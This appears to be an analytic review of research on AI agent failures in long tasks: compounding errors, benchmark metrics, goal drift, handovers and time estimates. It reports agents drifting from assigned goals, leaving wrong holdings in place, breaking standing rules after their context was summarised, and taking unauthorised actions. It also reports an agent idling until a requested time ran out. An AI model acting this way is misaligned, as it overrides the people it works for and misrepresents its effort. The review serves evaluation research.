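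These inquiries are better evidence that projects can fail in a particular way than that they often do. NASA's board could show how a misplaced lens in the corrector had given Hubble's mirror the wrong shape, because the corrector had survived in its original state. But we can't tell from one mirror how often engineers discount a correct test result without harmful consequences.

Evaluators of AI agents can collect the comparison cases that public inquiries lack. They already have logs of successful runs, and can search them for ignored warnings, conflicting tests and revised plans as thoroughly as they search the logs of failed runs. Ideally, the people reading the logs wouldn't know how each run ended.

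## Benchmark tests of errors on long agent tasks

Unlike an inquiry, a benchmark lets researchers count failures, because they can run agents on hundreds of tasks and check every result. Agents generally do worse on longer tasks. This may be because they have more chances to fail, or because each step is harder when it is part of a long task.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. If the agent improves to 99.9% per step, its chance over 1,000 steps rises to about 37%. A test of single steps would barely show that improvement, even though the agent now has the same chance of success on tasks ten times as long.

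*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's data on time horizons. Toby Ord of Oxford replaced steps with human working time and assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of it. The chance of success is then

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t and h are the human time and the 50% horizon, as in METR's curve, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive material. With a horizon of 10 hours, an agent has a 25% chance of completing a 20-hour task. It has an 80% chance only on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of up to nine minutes.

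Ord's formula also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both days' work right.

Ord compared this curve with METR's results without a formal statistical test, and found it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve. The two curves are close for tasks near the horizon but very different for much longer ones. The table shows both for an agent with a 10-hour horizon. The logistic column is based on METR's finding that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

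| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 87% | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 6% | 23% |
| 160 hours (a month) | 0.002% | 8% |

A month-long task has almost no chance of success on one curve and about a 1 in 12 chance on the other. None of the tasks behind either curve were close to that long, so the data can't show which curve is right.

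### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task, and found that it falls. Ord now expects agents to do better than his formula predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The simple arithmetic can be too pessimistic, partly because agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten, its chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired mistakes rises from 37% to 90%. An agent might also become less likely to fail as it learns more about a project.

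But an agent's failure rate can also appear to fall as it works longer, even if the rate is constant within each task, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose that for some agent, half of all tasks have a half-life of 40 hours and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of four-hour tasks overall. Ord's formula, fitted to that figure, would predict 4% success on 40-hour tasks, but the true figure is 25%, almost all of it from the easier tasks.

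Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when the 50% horizon is more than four times the 80% horizon, as METR usually finds, a falling, constant or rising failure rate could each have produced the same logistic curve. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which of them did.

Repeated runs of the same task might show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate, two runs of a four-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of an eight-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, the failure rate must rise at some point during the task. Zhao discusses an anonymous paper that used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and found that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's result.

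Even that finding depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption and found it was false.

### Steps that get harder in longer tasks

In Zhao's experiments, a model worked through a chain of simple sums in which each answer fed into the next. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Mistakes in the later steps can't explain the difference, because both counts cover only the first 24 steps.

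The result held in three further experiments. One used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, which did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. On Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps added little. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss. Material that the models didn't need yet seems to have hurt their performance, and an agent midway through a month-long project has plenty of such material around it. But these were small models without tools, so the effect on working agents could be much weaker.

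Past mistakes can make later steps harder too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only execution could go wrong. At each turn, the model looked up the values of given words in a supplied dictionary and added them to a running total. The tests mainly used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy per step fell over the turns, even in models that were almost perfect at the start.

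The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is plausibly because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been written so far. Larger models were no less prone to the effect, but models that reasoned before answering didn't show it. Both of Zhao's models also reasoned before answering, yet they still did worse on longer tasks. Reasoning may therefore keep past errors from causing new ones without preventing the decline on longer tasks.

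Self-conditioning affects a strict pass rate only if agents repair some of their mistakes, because otherwise the first mistake has already failed the run. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps until its first mistake, at step 50 of 200, and on 5% afterwards. It will make about seven or eight more mistakes, instead of the one or two it would have made at 1%, and each is undiscovered rework until somebody finds it.

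### Four metrics for long runs

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) propose four new metrics for long agent tasks. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses, and completed 23,392 runs. The tasks were divided equally among coding, web research and document processing, and their estimated human time ranged from under five minutes to more than two hours. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

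The most useful of the four is the graceful degradation score, which gives partial credit. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the subtasks the agent completed correctly. The average score across all ten models differs sharply by type of work.

| Type of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
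| Coding | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while coding tasks of the same length need 15 to 25, so human time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. Average pass rates also hide large differences between models. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Kimi K2.5 passed 82% of coding tasks and 84% of document tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B passed 12% and 54%.

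Because the subtasks run from easiest to hardest, an agent can also earn a respectable partial-credit score without reaching the part that makes the result usable. Crossrail's progress reports had the same weakness.

The second metric, the reliability decay curve, plots the chance that all repeated runs of a task succeed against the length of the task. The published curves instead show success in single runs, which does not measure consistency. Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than it would if steps failed independently, because one error leads to others.

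Khanal and colleagues' own data suggest the opposite. Their "long" tasks take a person at least 30 minutes and their "short" ones at most five, so a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. If failures were independent and equally likely in each minute, a model's success rate on long tasks should be no higher than its rate on short tasks raised to the sixth power. All ten models did better than that. DeepSeek V3, for example, should have passed at most 64% of long tasks but passed 85%. Khanal and colleagues had counted a long task as four short ones and picked out a model that did worse than predicted. Even on that assumption, eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

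Another problem with their explanation is that, for a given number of errors, clustering leaves more runs without any. If 100 errors fall at random across 100 runs, about 37 runs will have none, but if all the errors occur in the same ten runs, 90 will have none.

The third metric, the variance amplification factor, is the variance of success on longer tasks divided by the variance on shorter ones. The four strongest models scored between 2.4 and 2.6, and the two weakest scored below 0.5. The researchers therefore treat a high factor as a sign of capability and advise choosing models that have one.

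That advice is mistaken, because the factor mostly reflects the pass rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. Those rates alone imply a factor of 2.4, close to the reported 2.6. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, which implies a factor of 0.3, about the same as the reported value. A model that passed 99% of tasks at every length would be much better than MiniMax M2.5, but its factor of 1 would make it seem less capable.

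The meltdown onset point is meant to mark the step at which an agent stops working coherently and, for example, loops over the same calls. It relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls across tools. A meltdown begins when entropy over the last five calls rises above 1.711 bits.

Looping can't trigger this detector. An agent that calls one tool five times has an entropy of zero, and one that switches between two tools can't exceed 1 bit. To pass the threshold, an agent has to use at least four different tools in five calls. The normal bug-fixing steps of listing a folder, reading a file, editing it and running a test would be enough. The harness also stopped any run that repeated an identical call three times within six steps, so it cut off some of the clearest loops.

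This makes the researchers' "paradox" much less puzzling. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 scored best on the longest tasks but also had the highest meltdown rates, 19% and 13%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. It seems at least as likely that the detector flags agents that use their tools well.

Agents have to rely on notes in work that lasts weeks. In the second harness, agents could save notes that they saw again at every step, but this never improved a model's average score on tasks longer than 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. However, the runs were limited to 70 steps, so the agents had little time to forget anything, and the repeated notes used up part of a fixed text allowance. Notes could well improve scores in a run of several thousand steps.

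### Projects made of connected subtasks

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on much longer runs, using 32 everyday projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. The projects come from people of varied backgrounds and can take thousands of steps. Later stages depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones. Programs and written marking criteria, averaging 195 per project, determine which subtasks the agent has completed.

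No agent completed any of the 32 projects. The highest share of subtasks completed was 38.5% in a widely used harness and 31.5% in a minimal one. Given those rates, the lack of completed projects adds almost no information. If each project had ten subtasks and an agent completed each subtask independently with a probability of 38.5%, it would finish about one project in 14,000. Even at 80% per subtask, it would finish only about three of the 32.

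Agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a project than on the same subtasks given separately and marked the same way. Inside a project, an agent can inherit its own earlier mistakes and has more irrelevant material to deal with. Both could contribute to the gap, and they call for different remedies. To tell these causes apart, evaluators could correct all the earlier work in a project and then let the agent continue with its full history. Any remaining gap would be due to the length of the history or the errors still recorded in it, not to faulty files.

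Agents do much better on single everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at 100 such tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks and marking, so the difference between 62.5% and 38.5% doesn't measure how much task length affects performance.

Agents also struggle to take over a project partway through. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) tested six combinations of model and harness on 37 new requests for existing projects. Given a project's history and current files, an agent had to work out which earlier requirements still applied and then make the requested change. The agents fully delivered the change in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%).

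When Chen supplied a correct list of requirements, the rate rose only to 8.11%. The software still built in 96% of those attempts and passed tests of its existing functions in 91%, but it passed tests of the requested change in only 9%. A progress report that covered only the build and the existing functions would have looked excellent. Better records of requirements would have helped the FBI keep track of Virtual Case File, but they would not have made most of these attempts succeed.

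### Rebuilding whole programs

Agents have done far better at rebuilding existing software. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. They can run the original as often as they like, read its documentation and test their own version against sample cases. Their version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which they have never seen. The 25 target programs include interpreters and cryptography tools.

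One of them is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule, though most clients would accept them. The longest run that Epoch AI describes lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

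When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

If agents failed at a constant rate, the gotree result would be very unlikely. Ord's formula gives a 1% chance of completing even an 80-hour task, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, assuming the roughly 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for the previous version, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 may have a longer horizon, and the estimate of how long a human would take is a guess, but feedback probably explains much of the difference between the prediction and the result. An agent can compare its program with the original after every change, so it finds most mistakes before it has built much on them. In terms of the rework cycle, the agent still makes many errors but discovers them quickly.

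Agents may have succeeded partly by memorising code, since the target programs are open source and models have probably seen them in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they apparently had memorised. This suggests that memorisation isn't the main explanation, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

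MirrorCode and HandsOffBench therefore don't contradict each other. Both involve long runs of dependent work, but in MirrorCode the agent can check what it has built with an exact test that takes almost no effort to run. Most projects that take a person weeks fall between the two benchmarks, because only parts of them can be tested. An engineer can test whether a bridge design meets a load standard, but not whether the town will still want the bridge at the planned site.

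### What goes wrong in failed runs

Scores alone don't show what went wrong. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length as the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an eight-action task didn't count as long even if an agent took 50 actions. They then lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or joining separate tasks.

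To classify the failures, they used seven overlapping categories:

- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instruction
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- building on earlier errors
- running out of memory for relevant information
- forgetting a constraint

As tasks got longer, planning and memory problems came to account for most failures. In one planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. Robots could fail after as few as three consecutive actions, while agents on websites handled similar numbers of steps.

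The shift towards planning and memory is plausible, but the failure labels are weaker evidence than Zhao's experiments. A language model assigned most of them by reading the record of each run. Wang and colleagues checked the model against human experts on 40 runs, which is few for seven categories and four kinds of work. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.84 between the model and the humans, but only 0.61 among the human annotators. The annotators disagreed often enough about why a run failed that the exact share of each category is not very reliable.

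A label also doesn't establish a cause. Suppose an agent forgets its $200 spending limit in step 40 and then plans a $300 purchase. A reader could label this as forgetting or as bad planning. Restarting the run from step 39 with a reminder of the limit would help to show which label is right.

### What automatic marking leaves out

Automatic marking favours clearly defined tasks, so it leaves out projects in which much of the work is finding out what the client wants. The tasks it suits also tend to give agents clear feedback. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original time-horizon paper, METR's researchers read failed runs and found that newer models had become much better at adapting to mistakes but still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for information. Those models are now old, and the improvement since then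 may be larger on tasks with clear feedback than on tasks without it.

Tests also cover only what their writers thought to check. A rebuilt gotree could match the original's output on every test and still have code too tangled for any engineer to safely add a command. It would get a perfect score on MirrorCode, which compares only outputs.

Simulations also remove most of the other people involved. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as a bottleneck for testing agents on realistic tasks and uses a simulated user instead. This makes it practical to test 138 tasks, but a simulated user probably won't go on holiday, contradict a colleague or lose patience after repeated mistakes. HandsOffBench has 70 applications but doesn't include suppliers who deliver late.

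A simulated world is also easy to reset. An agent that pays the wrong invoice in a test loses a few marks, but a company might spend a week recovering the money after the same mistake. Nobody has to use the finished work either, so the agent's score doesn't reflect weaknesses that would only appear in, say, the third month of use.

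## Controlled experiments on goal drift in agents

An agent that makes few mistakes can still fail a long task through goal drift, by doing good work towards an objective nobody authorised. For example, an agent told to make a program faster without changing what it does might spend the second week adding features. The new code could pass every test and still be useless to the person who gave the instruction.

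Drift is hard to measure in ordinary work because there is often no clear record of what the agent should have been doing at each moment. Researchers have therefore built simulations in which each action serves either the assigned goal or a competing one.

### A fund manager under pressure

Much of this work builds on a stock-trading simulation by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and buys or sells stocks. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent can't serve both goals with the same money.

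The agent also receives messages that favour the other goal. Stakeholders complain about the fund's direction, and news articles describe its rivals' success. If the agent starts to drift, it sees articles that praise the new strategy. None of the messages tells it to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. They tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs per experiment. When the instructions simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions almost eliminated the drift.

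Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after temporarily pursuing another. In another test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions showed no drift in 240 runs.

The length of the history didn't seem to be the main cause of drift. Drift usually fell sharply when the researchers replaced the detour with an equally long message that repeated one token. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the amount of random text. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies, much as models in other experiments made more errors after seeing errors in the record. But an agent that copies random text can't use its trading tools and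 automatically gets the maximum drift score, so the experiment is better evidence of imitation than of a change of goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation again with seven newer models and GPT-4o mini. They scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

where "aligned" is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, "misaligned" is the money in the other group, and "total" is the whole budget. With 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. For a fully invested budget, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks. Unspent money counts half as much, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5 even if it has only stalled. An agent that corrects its portfolio can return to zero.

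All seven newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then received the history of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure in their own runs, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

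This is good evidence that an agent can stay on course by itself and still adopt another agent's drift, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens. Each stock-trading experiment had about ten repeats, and in this one they all continued from the same GPT-4o mini run. The repeats show how a model responds to that history, but another history might have been easier or harder to recover from. The tests ended in February 2026, and the developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones.

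The successor also inherited both a misleading history and a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, so its drift score was high before it made any decisions. The portfolio can't explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini bought more of the wrong stocks, but it may help explain why the models that named the right goal recovered only partly.

### Drift by omission

In Menon and colleagues' version of the goal-switching test, the agent had to cut emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then return to pursuing profit. The newer models consistently identified when to switch, but several didn't fully do so. With an inherited history and a 32-quarter emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the stocks held from the emissions phase.

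In drift by omission, an agent stops doing the wrong thing but leaves its results in place. Suppose a fund holds $90 million in the wrong stocks and the agent invests $10 million a quarter in the right ones. If prices don't change, 47% of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks after ten quarters, even though every purchase in that time was correct. Someone who read only the agent's messages and recent purchases would find no drift.

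Arike and colleagues scored drift by inaction separately, by checking how much of the portfolio remained in the wrong stocks at the end. It was consistently larger than drift by action. In software, an agent told to stop storing customers' home addresses might remove the field from the sign-up form and leave a million addresses in the database. Evaluators need to inspect the state of the work as well as the agent's latest actions.

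Some omissions result from reasonable readings of unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues added a line saying that the budget included existing investments, which the agent could sell. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal fully without that line but followed it consistently with it. Qwen3-235B's omission is harder to excuse because its instructions included the line. The model noted that two old holdings were reducing returns but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

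### Goals an agent might object to

Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to go by medical need. Drift was the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient came first. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so putting one uninsured patient first and the other last would give a score of 0.5.

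Most of the newer models held the goal here too, though less steadily than in the trading simulation. They recovered much better, however, after inheriting the history of an agent that had given in to pressure, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The researchers suggest that recovery was better because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they ran each experiment only five times and didn't test that explanation.

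The emergency room is also a flawed test of drift, because its score doesn't show whether an agent forgot its goal or departed from its instructions on principle. An agent that moves a dying, uninsured patient to the front may have done either.

The same problem affects a more realistic coding test in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). Agents handled 12 requests in random order under a standing rule, while comments in the code gave arguments against it. When the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth request. The model didn't drift in the same way when the rule favoured security.

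Because the order was random, harder requests at the end can't explain the increase. But every request also exposed the agent to more arguments for security, so the effects of time and pressure are hard to separate. To measure drift alone, evaluators should choose goals that the agent has no obvious reason to resist.

### Losing the goal and losing what it refers to

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which an agent loses the goal, from "binding drift", in which it keeps the goal but loses track of what the goal refers to. Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the March sales database. Commitment drift would be starting to redesign the sales dashboard instead, and binding drift would be archiving the May database. The two need different remedies, because reminding an agent to archive the database won't help if it thinks the May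 database is the right one.

Arjmandi's experiment adds little support. Agents played puzzle games in a harness that stored their plan outside the model. Removing the store raised the rate at which they abandoned the plan from 0 to 100%, but the agents without the store never saw the plan they were compared against, so they were unlikely to follow it. No version produced wrong-target errors, because ordinary code controlled the aiming. The main result comes from three runs per version on one game, and one of those runs gave no usable score for abandonment. No agent completed a level in 52 runs.

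*GTAGym* (2026), which tests recent models in a video game, gives clearer examples of both failures. Kimi-K3 correctly identified an objective on a rooftop but pursued a driving objective after the harness compressed its history. The rooftop objective later disappeared from its summary. GLM-5.3-Flash mixed up markers on the map and carried the mistake into later decisions. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common either failure is.

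### Authorised changes and vague instructions

Researchers have no agreed test for telling drift from sensible adaptation (*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, 2026). Some use "drift" very broadly. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply it to an agent that keeps searching for information about a film after finding the actress it needed. That wastes effort, but the agent may still be pursuing the right goal.

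Following an authorised change, such as the FBI's new requirements for Virtual Case File, isn't drift. An agent that ignored every new instruction would get a perfect score on a drift test, so evaluators also need to test whether agents follow authorised changes. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) used simulated customers who changed their requests partway through a conversation. In new airline tasks, GPT-4o picked up 92.2% of the changes without handing the customer to a human, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked up 48.6%. Both models are now old, but the test is still a useful complement to a drift test.

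Menon and colleagues tested something similar by reversing the goal in the agent's original instructions after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. In another test, a user message contradicted the original instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded in one run that its goal had changed. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the user had the authority to change the goal, which evaluators should settle before the run.

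Vague instructions cause a different problem. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied how clearly a request stated the action, its target and the possible damage. In 56–68% of the runs where agents acted, they affected the wrong object or did more than necessary. The tasks were too short for much drift, and the agents had mostly guessed what the user meant.

Agents exceed their limits far less often when those limits are stated. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 143 actions that went beyond what a benchmark allowed. In 132 of them, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. When the researchers added the rules and ran the tasks again, agents proposed no such actions in 384 runs.

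Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found the same pattern. Removing the stated limits raised the rate of unauthorised actions in Claude Code from 0 to 17.1%. They argue that a test shouldn't spell out the limits, because then the agent only has to follow the text. That makes sense for testing judgment, but a drift test needs to state the limits in writing at the start. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an agent that crosses a limit in the third week has drifted or never knew about it.

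### Why 30 steps say little about weeks of work

Ten 30-step runs without drift don't rule out a serious drift problem in longer runs. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 200 chance of starting to drift at each step. There would be about a 22% chance of seeing no drift in any of the ten runs, but fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs would finish without it. The real rate may be much lower, since most agents don't face constant pressure to abandon their goal, but the experiment is too small to show whether it is.

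The simulated quarters are also similar, and the agent can see its full instructions throughout. Over weeks of work, an agent faces many kinds of decisions and may have to rely on summaries of its earlier work. Failures also may not build up smoothly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, with no clear link to how full its working memory was. A short test could easily miss such a collapse.

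### Handovers between sessions

In a job that lasts weeks, an agent may work through a series of sessions, starting each new one with files, notes and a summary of the last. The summary can leave out a goal that the agent would otherwise have followed.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents standing rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules prohibited. Seven models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After the harness summarised the history once, they broke the rules in 30% of runs. With GLM-5.1, a summary that omitted the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and putting the rule back reduced this to zero. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones caused fewer violations, so 30% isn't a typical rate. From the user's point of view the agent has drifted, but the remedy is to keep the rule in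 the summary.

Summaries can describe a task accurately but leave out doubts about it. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents working together in companies, found that 137 of 146 initial handover summaries left out the uncertainty a manager had expressed. The scope of the task changed in at most 3.3% of cases, so a test that checked only whether the goal stayed the same would have missed most of the errors.

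An agent that takes over a task can still fail when it has the full history. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 739 simulated handovers, in which GPT-5.4 met every requirement 57.9% of the time when it had the complete record and 85.3% of the time when it was told the correct current state. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out which earlier facts and decisions still applied. Each task had only one handover, so the study can't show whether errors accumulate across twenty handovers.

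*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) is a good model for more controlled tests. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent at fixed points, such as its first edit, and froze the files. Successor agents then continued from identical files with no history, the full log, or one of two kinds of notes. The full log cut the median number of model actions and tool results by 57–59% and raised the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points.

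KC and Budathoki's method, which they didn't use to study drift, could separate the effects of the drifted work and its history, both of which Menon and colleagues' agents inherited. One successor agent would receive the work with its history, and another would receive the same work with only the original instructions. If only the first continued to drift, the history would be the cause.

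## Audits of agents' time estimates and work reports

Agents' forecasts and final reports go to the people who commissioned the work, unlike handover notes, which go to the next agent. Those people want to know how much time and money a long run will take before it starts, and what the agent did once it ends. Researchers can compare each of an agent's statements with a log of the run, whereas Keil and his colleagues had to ask managers how candid their reports were.

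### Working for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can control how long they work. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the time limits, and told agents to work for the full length of a specified time. Each agent attempted every task in three separate runs, each with a different requested duration. The durations usually increased by a factor of four, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. Agents could check the time, and a timer outside their environment recorded how long they took.

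The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models. A "typical miss" is the average factor by which the time was wrong in either direction. An agent asked to work for one hour misses by a factor of two if it works for 30 minutes or for two hours.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
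| Typical miss of the requested time | 2.86× | 1.77× | 1.18× |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical miss of forecasts | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over the requested time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after 30% of the requested time. It kept much closer to the requested time on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there is always more to do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's on 34 of the tasks, and most of the difference between the models remained.

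Working longer often doesn't improve an agent's score, so stopping early isn't always a fault. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, agents scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest, and on about a quarter they scored higher. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

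Researchers could classify the transcripts of 49 Astra runs on practical tasks that met the requested time. In 14 of them (29%), the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. No other runs ended this way, so the 14 were only 9% of all 158 classified runs, which also included exam questions and runs that missed the requested time. In another 24 of the 49, Astra spent the last part of the run re-checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. It was still changing the result or running a job it needed in only 11. A week-long run may therefore contain much less than a week's work, so evaluators should record when the agent last changed anything that mattered.

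Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, and each agent ran once per request. The study provides good evidence about work that lasts minutes or hours, but little about work that lasts weeks.

### Forecasts of time, cost and success

In a separate test, the same agents forecast how long each task would take them and then did it in a fresh run without a time limit. Most of the forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take (the planning fallacy). The median forecast was 15 minutes for each of the three agents, while the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

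A forecast can be too high because the agent works faster than it expected or because it does less work than it planned. If an agent allows 15 minutes to read 200 files and stops after reading 80, it will finish early. Comparing forecasts with running times can't show which of these happened. The results from file reviews described below suggest that agents often do less than the whole job.

Earlier models made larger errors. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested models' time estimates on 68 tasks that took them at most about 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, although two small open models tended to underestimate. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. GPT-4o estimated that some finished runs had taken 30 seconds when they had taken ten minutes.

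Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer, using 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task was quicker. GPT-5 got two right, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that models judge duration by apparent difficulty. The evidence is weak, because the other three models scored close to 50%. If all four had been guessing, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one did as badly as GPT-5.

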